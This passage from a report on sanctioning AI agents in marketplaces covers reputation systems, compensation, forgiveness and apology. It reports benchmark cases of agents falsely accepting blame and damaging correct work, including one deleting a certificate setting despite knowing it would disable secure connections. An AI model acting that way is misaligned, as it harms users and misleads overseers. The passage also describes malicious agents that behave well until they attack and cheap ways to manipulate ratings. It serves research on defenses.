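A malicious agent could attack, give good answers until its standing recovers and then attack again. Zhang and colleagues tested two related strategies on 100 programming tasks, with three malicious agents out of ten. In the first, the malicious agents behaved well for 30 tasks and then attacked on every task. MiniRep scored 1 to 3 percentage points higher than the best of seven other methods in all four versions of this test. In the second, only some of the malicious agents attacked at a time, depending on their current standing,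 so that the others could recover. MiniRep did better than the best alternative once, equally well twice and worse once. One percentage point is a single task, so these differences may be due to chance, and the results are little evidence that the recovery rule withstands agents that take turns.

These tests measured the quality of the final answers and how often attacks succeeded, but not how often honest agents lost influence by mistake. The approach also works only if getting an extra answer takes few resources. It is harder to apply to sellers, because several agents can answer the same question but usually only one seller can fill an order.

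### A marketplace that gives second chances

Binmad and Li simulated a market with 50 sellers and 100 buyers over 2,000 periods. In each period, up to 20 randomly chosen sellers became defective. Each seller had a score between −1 and 1 that rose with successful sales and fell with defective ones, and sellers below 0 counted as untrustworthy. In the unforgiving version, a buyer who met an untrustworthy seller looked for another one, up to three times. In the forgiving version, the buyer still traded if the seller's "forgiveness value" was above 0.5, with a limit of two such exceptions.

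With 20 defective sellers per period, the forgiving market completed up to 50% of all possible transactions, compared with 22% in the unforgiving one. The forgiving market also had about half as many untrustworthy sellers, and its buyers spent less on switching.

These results apply better to false sanctions than to real offenders. The simulation chose defective sellers at random, so a seller with a low score had been unlucky and was no more likely than any other to fail the next time. Giving it another chance did little harm. The forgiveness values were also based on random numbers, so the simulation did not test whether the factors they are supposed to combine, such as intent and severity, identify the right sellers to forgive. A dishonest seller would use each new chance to cheat again, although a limit of two would cap the damage from each identity.

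### How a false verdict spreads

So far, the host could correct a score by changing one agent's record. This is harder if agents' scores depend on each other. *EigenTrust*, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves trusted. Johnson combines it with beta reputation to set voting weights, so correcting α and β repairs only part of an agent's weight. The calculation works as follows:

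1. Each agent rates every other agent by subtracting its bad experiences with that agent from its good ones. Negative results count as zero.
2. Each agent's ratings are divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Each agent passes its current trust on to others in proportion to these ratings. A fixed share of all trust, for example 15%, goes to a preset group instead.
4. The system repeats the third step until the numbers stop changing.

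Suppose agent A trusts only B, and B trusts C and D equally. C divides its trust between A and D, and D divides its trust between A and C. If the preset group includes all four, each ends up with a quarter of the trust. C and D then lower their ratings of A to zero because of a false verdict.

| Agent | Trust before the verdict | Trust after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, falsely accused | 0.25 | 0.04 |
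| B, trusted by A | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Nobody accused B, but it loses almost three-quarters of its trust because A was its only supporter. C and D gain from the verdict, which gives them a reason not to correct their ratings.

If the host only sets A's trust back to 0.25, the next round of the calculation lowers it to 0.04 again. The host has to restore C's and D's ratings of A and then repeat the whole calculation. This is quick, but it is harder to find out which ratings changed because of the verdict, since C might also have had a bad experience with A. The system should therefore store the reason for each rating change.

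Counting negative totals as zero can also delay recovery. If C had ten good experiences with A and counts the verdict as 25 bad ones, the total is −15. C's rating of A then stays at zero through the next 15 good experiences.

Members of a dishonest group could exploit the way restored trust spreads by supporting each other, so that one successful appeal raises trust in all of them. If the host suspects that a cleared agent's supporters are working together, it should check them separately.

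Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, a draft standard for a trust registry, leaves such corrections to the individual agents. An agent can join a group if a chain of endorsements connects that agent to the group's gatekeeper. An agent that no longer trusts another can withdraw its endorsement or issue a denial, which overrides other agents' endorsements in its own decisions. It has to sign a new endorsement to undo a withdrawal, and it has to clear a denial separately. Every agent that reacted to a false verdict may therefore have to take one or both of these steps, and the host can't take them on its behalf.

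### Correcting feedback in public registries

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for public registries that give AI agents an identity and collect ratings from their clients. Only the client who gave a rating can revoke it, so no host or panel can cancel a false rating for everyone. A revoked rating stays in the registry, marked as revoked, but is left out of the average. Anyone can attach a response to a rating, such as evidence of a refund, but this doesn't change the average.

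These limits matter because false ratings are cheap. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the registries on three blockchains up to May 2026. Manipulating an agent's reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. A client can rate an agent without a stake or any previous dealings with it, and can enter almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero. The agent would then need about 29,500 new ratings of 100 to bring its average back to 95, unless the attacker revoked the false rating, for which they could demand payment.

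An earlier draft of the standard limited ratings to between 0 and 100, so a single false rating of zero would have lowered that agent's average by less than 0.1. The draft also required clients to get an agent's signed permission before rating it. This would have stopped strangers from leaving ratings, but a dishonest agent could have refused permission to clients likely to complain.

A marketplace can choose which clients to include instead of using the plain average, so it can leave out one that it has found to be dishonest. This is the closest thing to a reversal that the registry offers, but it doesn't affect how anyone else calculates the average.

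Removing suspicious clients' ratings can also leave an agent with no score. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake accounts among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without those reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on the Base blockchain would have no valid feedback. An honest agent in this group would have to start again as a newcomer.

A correction on one blockchain also does not reach the others. According to *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, about 194,000 ratings are tied to the registries of individual blockchains. The post's author runs one agent on three blockchains, where it has three separate scores and nothing to prove that the scores belong to the same agent. This separation keeps a false rating from spreading, but it also lets a violator escape a bad record by moving to another blockchain.

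Unlike in EigenTrust, false verdicts probably don't spread far through these registries for now. Another post on the forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that agents rarely rate each other and the network of ratings is sparse.

### Who pays for a mistake

A host can easily return a stake it has only locked, but the stake is often the smaller part of the loss. Cases at Appeals Centre Europe take 65 days on average. If a host holds a $500 stake for that long, the lost interest at 10% a year is about $9. An agent that usually earns $300 a week would lose about $2,800 in income over the same period.

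The host can estimate the agent's lost income by taking its average earnings over several months before the sanction and subtracting anything it earned elsewhere during the sanction. A dishonest operator might inflate this average with fake sales, or deliberately trigger a known false alarm because compensation pays more than its agent's work. The host could make both less attractive by verifying sales and paying slightly less than the estimated loss.

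Compensation also gives the host a reason to avoid suspending innocent agents. In the earlier example, a week's suspension cost an innocent agent $300 and prevented $100 of harm if the agent was guilty. Suppose the host has to refund the $100 to buyers if it lets a violation pass, but loses $15 in fees if it suspends an innocent agent. The host minimizes its expected loss by suspending any agent whose probability of guilt exceeds 15/115, or 13%. A single flag gives a probability of 27%, so the host would suspend all 67 flagged agents, 49 of them innocent. If it also had to pay innocent agents their $300, the threshold would rise to 76%, and it would need a second independent flag before suspending an agent.

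This works only if innocent agents receive the money. If 10% of them appeal and reviewers are right 90% of the time, the host pays an average of only $27 per false suspension. Its threshold is then about 30%, barely above what a single flag provides. Reviewing every suspension automatically would solve most of this problem. The reviewers should be independent of the host, which has a reason to admit fewer mistakes if it must pay for each one.

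Liability can also make a host too lenient. If buyers bear the harm from violations and the host loses only $5 from each one, full compensation raises its threshold to 98%. The host should therefore be liable for at least part of the harm from violations it fails to act on.

The money could come from several sources:

- **The host.** This gives it the strongest reason to avoid mistakes, though it will probably pass some of the cost on through higher fees.
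- **Fines from violators.** If each confirmed violator pays $100, a marketplace that acts on a single flag collects $1,800 a week but owes its 49 innocent agents $14,700. With two independent flags, it collects about $1,600 and owes less than $750.
- **A levy on all participants.** With two independent flags, this would cost each of the 1,000 agents less than $1 a week. It spreads the risk but gives the host no reason to improve.
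- **The reporter.** This is fair if the reporter invented the accusation, but it would discourage honest reports if it also applied to reasonable mistakes.

Ideally, the host would pay the innocent agent first and then recover the money from anyone who fabricated evidence, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the host to find the culprit.

### What happens to people who are exonerated

Courts also treat clearing a person and repairing the harm as separate steps. Britain's Post Office scandal resembles the case of a faulty monitor. More than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted after the accounting software Horizon reported shortfalls, many of which did not exist. In 2024, Parliament overturned hundreds of the remaining convictions at once, but the people affected still had to claim compensation through a separate scheme.

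In England and Wales, a person whose conviction is overturned is not automatically entitled to state compensation. Since 2014, compensation has required a new fact showing beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not commit the offence. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. The Court of Appeal overturned his conviction in 2023, but he did not receive his first compensation payment until 2025.

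In the United States, federal law limits compensation to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment, or $100,000 a year for people sentenced to death. State rules vary, and some states have no compensation law. In many states, exonerated people must also apply to clear their criminal records, so a wrongful conviction can still appear in a background check after a court has overturned it.

A host can avoid these gaps by having the system make every repair automatically when a reviewer reverses a sanction. The system should recompute the score, release the stake, reopen access, notify everyone who received the verdict and calculate the compensation, without requiring the operator to apply for each step.

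Requiring separate proof of innocence would also make little sense in the marketplace. If reviewers check every penalty there, about 44 of the 46 agents they clear are innocent. Requiring proof would save the host at most two undeserved payments, but it could deny compensation to many innocent agents that can't prove their innocence.

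## Forgiveness, apology and restorative justice

A host can correct an agent's score and return its stake, but many agents meet in places where nobody has that power. If one agent wrongly concludes that another has cheated it, only those two can end the dispute. Even when a host reverses a sanction, the agent's former partners don't have to trade with it again.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

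Suppose two agents, A and B, exchange data every round. Each can cooperate by sending what it promised or defect by sending nothing. If both cooperate, each gains 3, and if both defect, each gains 1. If only one defects, it gains 5 and the other gains 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent always gains more in a single round by defecting, but both gain more if both cooperate than if both defect.

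Tit-for-tat is a strategy for playing this game repeatedly. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. The table shows what happens if B wrongly records A's first delivery as missing.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | B misreads A's move as a defection |
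| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | B retaliates for round 1 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | A retaliates for round 2 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | B retaliates for round 3 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | A retaliates for round 4 |

The two agents now take turns retaliating, and each earns an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3. Another mistake can end the retaliation or make it worse. If B overlooks A's defection in round 3, both cooperate in round 4. If A instead misreads B's cooperation in round 3, both defect until one of them makes another mistake. If each agent is equally likely to misread cooperation and defection, each cooperates only half the time in a long game, however rare the mistakes are, and their average falls to 2.25 per round.

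### Generous and contrite tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability g, meaning it cooperates instead of retaliating. A higher g ends feuds sooner, but if g is too high, cheating becomes profitable.

A player that always defects against this strategy gains 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g. This is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as g is at most one half. A player can do better by alternating between defection and cooperation. Its defections always gain 5, because they follow a round in which it cooperated. Its cooperative moves gain 3 if the other player forgives the previous defection and 0 otherwise. The average is (5 + 3g)/2, which is at most 3 only if

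g ≤ 1/3.

Generous tit-for-tat should therefore forgive one defection in three. After a single misreading, two such players retaliate an average of twice between them before one forgives. If each misreads 5% of the other's moves, they cooperate about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary tit-for-tat.

A little generosity also helps people. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that random errors reduced cooperation when a participant's partner played strict tit-for-tat. A partner that gave slightly more than it had received overcame this effect.

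Contrite tit-for-tat relies on *standing*. An agent loses good standing if it defects without justification, and regains it by cooperating. A defection is justified if the agent is in good standing and the other is not, so a deserved punishment doesn't count as an offence. The strategy defects only when it has this justification.

Suppose A and B both play contrite tit-for-tat, and A means to cooperate but its upload fails. A loses its good standing, and B retaliates in the next round. A recognises the retaliation as deserved and cooperates, which restores its standing, and from then on both cooperate. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compared this strategy with generous tit-for-tat in tournaments where players' moves sometimes went wrong. Generous tit-for-tat was very effective against players that had not adapted to such errors, but contrite tit-for-tat restored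 cooperation even faster among players that had.

Contrition does not help if B only misreads A's move. A knows that it sent the data, so it sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked offence and retaliates in turn. B then sees a second offence, and the moves are the same as in the table above. Most false sanctions are misreadings of this kind. Contrite tit-for-tat can therefore resolve them only if both agents accept the same record, such as a signed receipt for each delivery, whereas generous tit-for-tat does not require them to agree about who was right.

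Agents can also limit how long any punishment lasts. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which players can revise their moves until a deadline. If either player departs from the agreed plan, both defect for a set fraction of the remaining time, then return to the plan whatever happened during the punishment. In simulations, this held up better against errors than punishing until the deadline. The punishment in *Test-then-Punish*, by contrast, is permanent.

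### How people respond to possible mistakes

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play a repeated prisoner's dilemma when moves can go wrong. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. In most versions, the computer reversed each chosen move with a probability of 1/8. Players learned when it had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's.

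The researchers distinguished leniency, which means not retaliating against a partner's first defection, from forgiveness, which means cooperating again after retaliating. The table shows the results when the partner gained four times what the cooperator gave up.

| Chance that a move is reversed | Lenient after a first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating | Cooperation overall |
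|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Players were more lenient when a defection could have been an accident, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Common strategies were to wait for two or three defections before retaliating. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a replication database entry, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

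Leniency was profitable only if cooperation was valuable enough. When cooperating gave the partner only 1.5 times what it cost the cooperator, always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most. Partners can also exploit lenient strategies. For example, a player that retaliates only after two defections in a row never punishes a partner that defects every other round. An agent should therefore keep a count of the violations it forgives.

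Rand and Fudenberg found that players cooperated about as much as in games without errors when they could see each other's intended moves. For AI agents, a log could provide similar evidence of intent by showing that an agent sent its data but the network dropped it. An agent's own statement that it meant to cooperate is much weaker evidence.

### When every agent keeps its own opinion

In a larger group, agents often have to decide whether to help an agent they have never dealt with. They may help those with a good reputation and refuse the rest, a practice known as *indirect reciprocity*. It works best when everyone shares one set of reputations. If each agent keeps its own, a false accusation can leave agents with different opinions of the accused, which may then affect how they judge everyone who deals with that agent.

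Suppose A thinks C is good, but B wrongly thinks C is bad. Both then watch D decide whether to help C. The rule A and B use to judge others determines whether they also disagree about D.

| Rule | D helps C | D refuses to help C | Cooperation with shared reputations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Image scoring*: helping is good and refusing is bad | Both think D is good | Both think D is bad | 51% |
| *Simple standing*: only refusing a good agent is bad | Both think D is good | A thinks D is bad, B thinks D is good | 75% |
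| *Stern judging*: agents should help good agents and refuse bad ones | A thinks D is good, B thinks D is bad | A thinks D is bad, B thinks D is good | 96% |
| *Shunning*: only helping a good agent is good | A thinks D is good, B thinks D is bad | Both think D is bad | 24% |

The last column comes from a simulation in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). Stern judging did best in that simulation, but without shared reputations it spreads every disagreement, whatever D does. According to *We both think you did wrong* (2023), a single disagreement can cascade through a population until all opinions are bad or practically random, even if nobody makes another mistake. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) describes how a population can split into many hostile groups under a related rule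 called Judging.

Simple standing is more robust than stern judging because helping never causes a disagreement. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a proof that simple standing can sustain cooperation when agents hold private and sometimes mistaken opinions, and that stern judging cannot. Cooperation is still very hard to maintain under these conditions, according to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023).

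Pires and colleagues also asked 21 language models to judge thousands of short stories in which one person helped or refused to help another. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. They differed over how to treat people with a bad reputation, and most fell between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to stern judging. In the simulation, its judgements produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same reputations, but almost none when opinions were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, produced a moderate amount in both cases. Newer models may judge differently, but a group without a shared record should still test its agents' judgements before relying on them, because a strict model could turn one false accusation into many.

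Groups can also lose the ability to recover. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models games in which three players contribute to a common pool. Cooperation was most robust under rules by which a player in good standing contributes if both others are good but withholds its contribution if exactly one is bad. In 12 of the 128 successful pairs of such a rule and a strategy, reputations had a tipping point. If too few players started in good standing, nearly everyone ended up with a bad reputation and stayed that way.

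The players were trapped because these 12 rules gave a bad player no credit for anything it did among other bad players. In two-player games, by contrast, an occasional mistake in a player's favour is enough to start a recovery. Agents should therefore be able to regain good standing whatever the reputation of those around them. If a faulty monitor has given most of a group a bad reputation, resetting all reputations may be better than waiting for each agent to rebuild its own.

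### Apology as a costly signal

An agent could use an apology to tell its victim that a defection was a mistake and will not happen again. But if apologising requires no sacrifice, an agent that intends to cheat again can apologise too. An apology is a *costly signal* if it involves a sacrifice that makes sense only for an agent that plans to cooperate.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, used simulated populations to study how large a sacrifice an apology must involve. Before a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can give up a small part of its payoff to propose an agreement to cooperate. Either player may later break the agreement, on purpose or by accident. The other player can then end the agreement and collect compensation. Agents copy strategies that earn more, so these strategies spread.

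Without apologies, the most successful agents proposed agreements, cooperated until something went wrong and then defected for the rest of the game. This limited cheating but also ended good partnerships over a single accident. When offenders could offer an apology payment and victims could forgive them, cooperation rose, provided the payment was neither too small nor too large.

*Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* (Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2016) shows that the cost of an apology has both a lower and an upper limit in a population where 10% of moves went wrong. Cooperating cost an agent 1 per round. If an apology cost less than about 1, agents that defected and apologised every round took over. With an apology cost of 0.5, for example, an agent saved 1 by defecting and still gained 0.5 after apologising. Cooperation then fell below the level that revenge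 alone had achieved. If an apology cost too much, agents no longer benefited from apologising and revenge became the better strategy again.

The lower limit on the cost of an apology is the same idea as the smallest penalty that deters. In the model, the victim notices every defection. If victims noticed only half, an apology would have to cost at least twice what the offender saved by defecting. But the model has no false accusations, since anyone asked to apologise has defected, even if by accident. An innocent agent that had to make a costly apology to keep a partner would in effect be fined.

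Guilt can work similarly. Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* describes simulations by Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues in which 900 simple agents played with their neighbours. After defecting, some agents gave up points until they cooperated again, but only if their partner also gave up points for its own defections. This strategy often spread and made most interactions cooperative. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock cautioned that it is hard to say what would count as a verifiable loss for a real AI system, because a chatbot loses almost nothing by saying sorry.

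### Apologies by language-model agents

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma after apologising. The researchers told two copies of the same model how each had supposedly moved in the previous round. Each agent then decided whether to apologise and saw the other's decision before choosing its next move. The experiments covered four models and 8,640 pairs.

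When apologies were free, how well they predicted cooperation depended heavily on the model. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73% of cases if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After both agents had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often with an apology (49% of cases) than without one (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised for exploiting a partner, and then cooperated in 96% and 99% of cases respectively. The exploited partner cooperated in only 66% and 46% of cases, so even a reliable apology often failed to restore cooperation.

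Some agents also apologised when they had done nothing wrong. Without information about earlier rounds, Mistral apologised every time it had cooperated and its partner had defected. All 30 of these games ended with both agents defecting. An apology from such a model is therefore not evidence that it was at fault or that it will cooperate.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers the 30 games per model in which the agent had exploited a cooperative partner.

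| Model | Games with compensation | Average transfer | Both cooperated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Gemini's results are the best evidence that compensation might help. Gemini cooperated after all 30 apologies, while its partner cooperated in all eight games with compensation but only four of the 22 without. In Claude's games, cooperation was less common with compensation. Both agents cooperated in only three of the 14 games with it, compared with nine of the 16 without. The agents chose when to pay, so neither comparison shows what effect compensation had.

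The experiment is also a weak test of the theory of costly apology, because the game ended after the next move and an agent had no future partnership to protect. Confusion about the rules may have caused some of the failures, since Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed "cooperating" on the option that meant defecting. Either way, an agent deciding whether to forgive should rely on what its partner does over the next few rounds, and keep those first transactions small.

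### Restorative justice

Restorative justice is a process in which an offender, the people harmed and their community agree how to repair the harm. A typical conference has four steps:

1. A facilitator speaks to each side separately. The offender accepts responsibility, and both sides agree to take part.
2. The offender describes what happened, and those affected explain what it did to them.
3. The group agrees on a repair, such as an apology, a payment or some work.
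4. Someone checks that the offender has done what was agreed, and the community accepts the offender back.

The best evidence that restorative justice works comes from criminal cases. In a 2013 review for the Campbell Collaboration, Strang and colleagues combined ten randomised trials of face-to-face conferences between offenders and victims. The trials included about 1,900 offenders. Conferences modestly reduced repeat offending over the following two years, and victims who took part were more satisfied with how their case was handled. In the seven British trials, the prevented crime would have cost roughly four to eight times as much as the conferences.

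The trials included only offenders who had already agreed to take part. The comparison is fair because the offenders in both groups were willing, but the results do not apply to people who deny the offence. It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on remorse or on facing the victim, which may have no equivalent in a language-model agent.

Research on restorative justice in online communities has so far focused on whether it is practical. Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi (2023) interviewed 23 members of communities around the game Overwatch, including victims, offenders and moderators. They found a need for restorative justice, but also cultural, technical and resource obstacles in communities used to removing posts and banning people. A restorative conference takes hours of a trained person's time, and many offenders have little reason to attend if they can open a new account instead. Those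 hours could be less of a burden for AI agents, but agents can replace their identities at least as easily.

Public responses to harm caused by AI systems rarely include repair. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, analysed 1,060 incidents and found some communication from those responsible in 51% of them but compensation in only 6%. The incidents came mainly from news reports, so private repairs may be missing. Still, a group that adopts restorative justice for its agents should record whether repair took place, because statements of regret are much more common.

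### Agents that accept false blame

The main difficulty is that a restorative process normally starts with the offender accepting responsibility. An innocent agent should refuse, but if agents willing to repair the harm receive lighter sanctions, it may be sanctioned more heavily for refusing than for confessing falsely. Many agents also accept blame without this incentive.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely accused 14 models of causing a problem with work that was correct. Their benchmark has 365 tasks, such as maintaining a web server's settings. The agent could find evidence supporting the existing work, but the facts that would have disproved the accusation were in systems it could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing information.

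The table shows the results for six models. The last column applies them to the marketplace from earlier sections, where 18 of the 67 flagged agents are guilty. It assumes that every guilty agent confesses and that innocent agents accept blame as often as in the benchmark.

| Model | Accepted at least some blame | Damaged correct work | Chance that a confessing agent is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
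| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 13% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 20% | 81% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29% | 27% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 48% | 47% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 60% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 69% | 60% | 35% |

Before any confession, a flagged agent in the marketplace has a 27% chance of being guilty, and a confession from Qwen 3.5 9B raises that chance only a little. If all the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a restorative process that accepted every agent that confessed would enrol 18 guilty agents and about 20 innocent ones. A host can measure how often its own agents confess falsely by accusing them of violations it knows did not happen.

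Some agents rejected the blame, or found evidence that their work was correct, and damaged it anyway. In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed a certificate setting for a website error. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the setting even though it recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that the deletion would disable secure connections. Three other models given the same evidence left the setting in place and asked the certificate provider to check.

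Accusations from someone in authority caused the most damage of any kind of pressure tested. A notice from a marketplace host would probably have a similar effect. A false sanction could then cause further harm if an honest seller's agent "fixes" accurate listings or cancels valid orders. The host should therefore say in the notice that the case is still undecided, ask for records, and tell the agent not to change any work until the case is decided.

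Mao and colleagues tested two similar safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. One was an instruction to look for new, checkable evidence before undoing finished work. It reduced the share of runs with a false confession from 39% to 17% and the share with damage from 42% to 13%. The other was a program that blocked destructive actions when the agent's recent messages suggested it was giving in to an accusation. This reduced the share of runs with damage slightly further, to 11%. The benchmark contains only false accusations, so it does not show how often these safeguards would stop an agent from correcting a real mistake.

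### What can start before anyone establishes the facts

Several parts of restorative justice do not depend on who was at fault. Suppose a buyer in the marketplace reports that a seller's agent took $40 and delivered nothing. The host can ask the buyer what it lost and what it needs now. It should ask the seller's operator the same questions, since a false accusation harms the accused. These conversations alone may settle the matter, for example if the parcel went to an old address.

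Repair can also come before punishment. The host can refund the $40 from a common fund or arrange a second delivery while it investigates. If the seller had to pay at this stage, the refund would be a sanction, and the host would need enough evidence to justify it. A seller may offer a refund voluntarily, but the host should record it as goodwill, not as an admission of fault. Otherwise, innocent sellers will learn not to offer refunds.

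A host can likewise plan an agent's return when it imposes any restriction. Besides setting an end date, the host can state what the agent may do afterwards, such as take ten small orders in the first week. This helps an innocent agent without requiring it to show remorse, and a guilty agent must behave well to keep its access.

The host should establish that the agent broke the rule, using evidence other than the agent's confession, before any apology, promise to change or compensation from the accused. After that, a restorative process mostly has to involve the operator, who can carry out what was agreed. The agent can help by explaining its records, but its apology adds little unless tests have shown that this model's apologies predict its later behavior.

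An operator that still denies the violation after the finding should be able to appeal without losing the chance of an early return. If only those who admit guilt can return early, the scheme punishes innocent agents for telling the truth.

### When the sanctioner was wrong

After a false sanction, the host or agent that imposed it caused the harm, so it can take the offender's role in the restorative process. The sanctioner has good reason to accept responsibility, because the reversal has already established that the sanction was wrong. Besides making the repairs described earlier, it should ask the sanctioned agent's operator what losses the sanction caused, because a standard formula for lost income can miss losses such as a customer that left permanently.

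The same approach works between two agents without a host. In the example at the start of this section, B retaliated in round 2 because it had misread A's delivery. Suppose A then shows B a signed receipt. Under the rules of standing, B's retaliation was unjustified, so A may defect once in return while B cooperates. Over these two rounds, each agent earns 5, compared with 6 if B had made no mistake.

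Compensation is better for both. If B gives A the 3 points that A lost and both cooperate in the next round, A earns the full 6 and B still earns 5. Revenge would have left A with one point less and gained B nothing.

B may object that it acted in good faith, and if the group treats every honest mistake as an offence, agents may stop reporting or punishing real violations. To avoid this, the group can require B to repair the loss without lowering B's reputation. If B refuses to repair the loss, or keeps making the same mistake after seeing the receipts, it has broken a rule, and the others can reasonably hold that against it.

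## Testing a sanctioning scheme

A host should test its scheme before launch and keep testing it afterwards, because the agents and the monitor will both change. There is no standard way to do this yet. Reid and colleagues recommend controls that depend on closing gaps in method, and they list the evaluation of multi-agent systems as one of those gaps.

### What to measure

The table defines six measures. The first three examples assume that the marketplace suspends all 67 flagged agents for a week, at a cost of $300 each. The last three examples are invented.

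| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False sanctions per innocent agent | False sanctions in a week, divided by all innocent agents | 49/980 = 0.05 |
| Share of violations sanctioned | Sanctioned violations, divided by all violations | 18/20 = 90% |
| Severity imposed on innocent agents | Total cost of false sanctions, divided by all innocent agents | 49 × $300/980 = $15 a week |
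| Time to reversal | Time until the host has reversed half of all false sanctions | 29 days |
| Share of lost score and work recovered | Score and jobs after reversal, compared with similar agents that were never sanctioned | 4 jobs a week against 8, or 50% |
| Repeat violations after return | Share of returning violators that offend again within a month | 3 of 18, or 17% |

The severity of sanctions has to be measured separately, because counting sanctions gives a warning the same weight as an exclusion. If the host wrongly asks 5% of innocent agents for an explanation, and this costs each of them $1, the average loss across all innocent agents is 5 cents. If it wrongly excludes 0.1% of them, and this costs each of those agents $10,000, the average loss is $10.

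The time to reversal should include false sanctions that have not yet been reversed. Suppose the host sanctions 49 innocent agents and clears 26 of them, usually within five days but sometimes only after a month. The typical cleared agent waited five days, but the median for all 49 is 29 days, because the 25th reversal comes on day 29.

Agents may commit fewer violations after a penalty even if the penalty had no effect, because hosts tend to catch agents during an unusually bad spell and many would have improved anyway. To test whether fines reduce repeat violations more than warnings do, a host can choose at random which minor violators get each, then compare the two groups. It should monitor both groups equally closely, since closer monitoring finds more violations.

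### Four tests before launch

The first test is a simulation in which the host decides which agents break the rules, so it knows which sanctions are false. The same runs can include the pre-test of whether agents respond to penalties. The runs have to use every part of the scheme at least once, which Johnson's simulation did not do with its escalation ladder.

The host should also check what its metrics measure. In their first study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues called a simulated town stable if at least half the agents survived, the agents passed a vote on the last day, and crime stayed within a limit. Many agents died because they forgot to recharge, so the test measured the town's economy more than its crime.

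Violators that follow a fixed script are too easy to defend against. After testing their market with scripted violators, Ng and Shen had a language model play the violators and rewrote its instructions five times. The most harmful version mentioned real trades between honest agents and added accusations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It also flooded honest agents with fake proposals. Against this version, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other over 50 rounds, compared with 1,912 against the scripted violators. A simulation of a sanctioning scheme should include accusations like these, because they could also lead to false sanctions.

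Next, the host can run the monitor on real agents without acting on its flags. Reviewers check a random sample of flagged agents to find out how many are innocent. Checking unflagged agents is much less productive because so few are violators. In the marketplace, only two of the 933 unflagged agents broke the rule, so a sample of 100 would probably contain neither. To measure the detection rate, the host should have its own test agents commit harmless violations.

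This second test can make the monitor's flags look more reliable than they will be after launch. If penalties reduce the number of violators from 20 to 5, the monitor will flag about 4.5 violators and 50 innocent agents a week. The probability that a flagged agent is guilty then falls from 27% to 8%, even though the monitor's error rates have not changed.

In the third test, the host adds cases in which it knows the agent is innocent. It can run test agents that follow the rules, including some that use unusual wording or take odd but legitimate jobs. It can also file false reports against them. Reviewers should not know which cases are tests, and some of the test agents should appeal, so that the host learns how often and how fast its procedure clears innocent agents.

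Outsiders can use the same method to check the host. The 55 false reports in the town with a dishonest host were such a test, because the researchers knew every accused agent was innocent.

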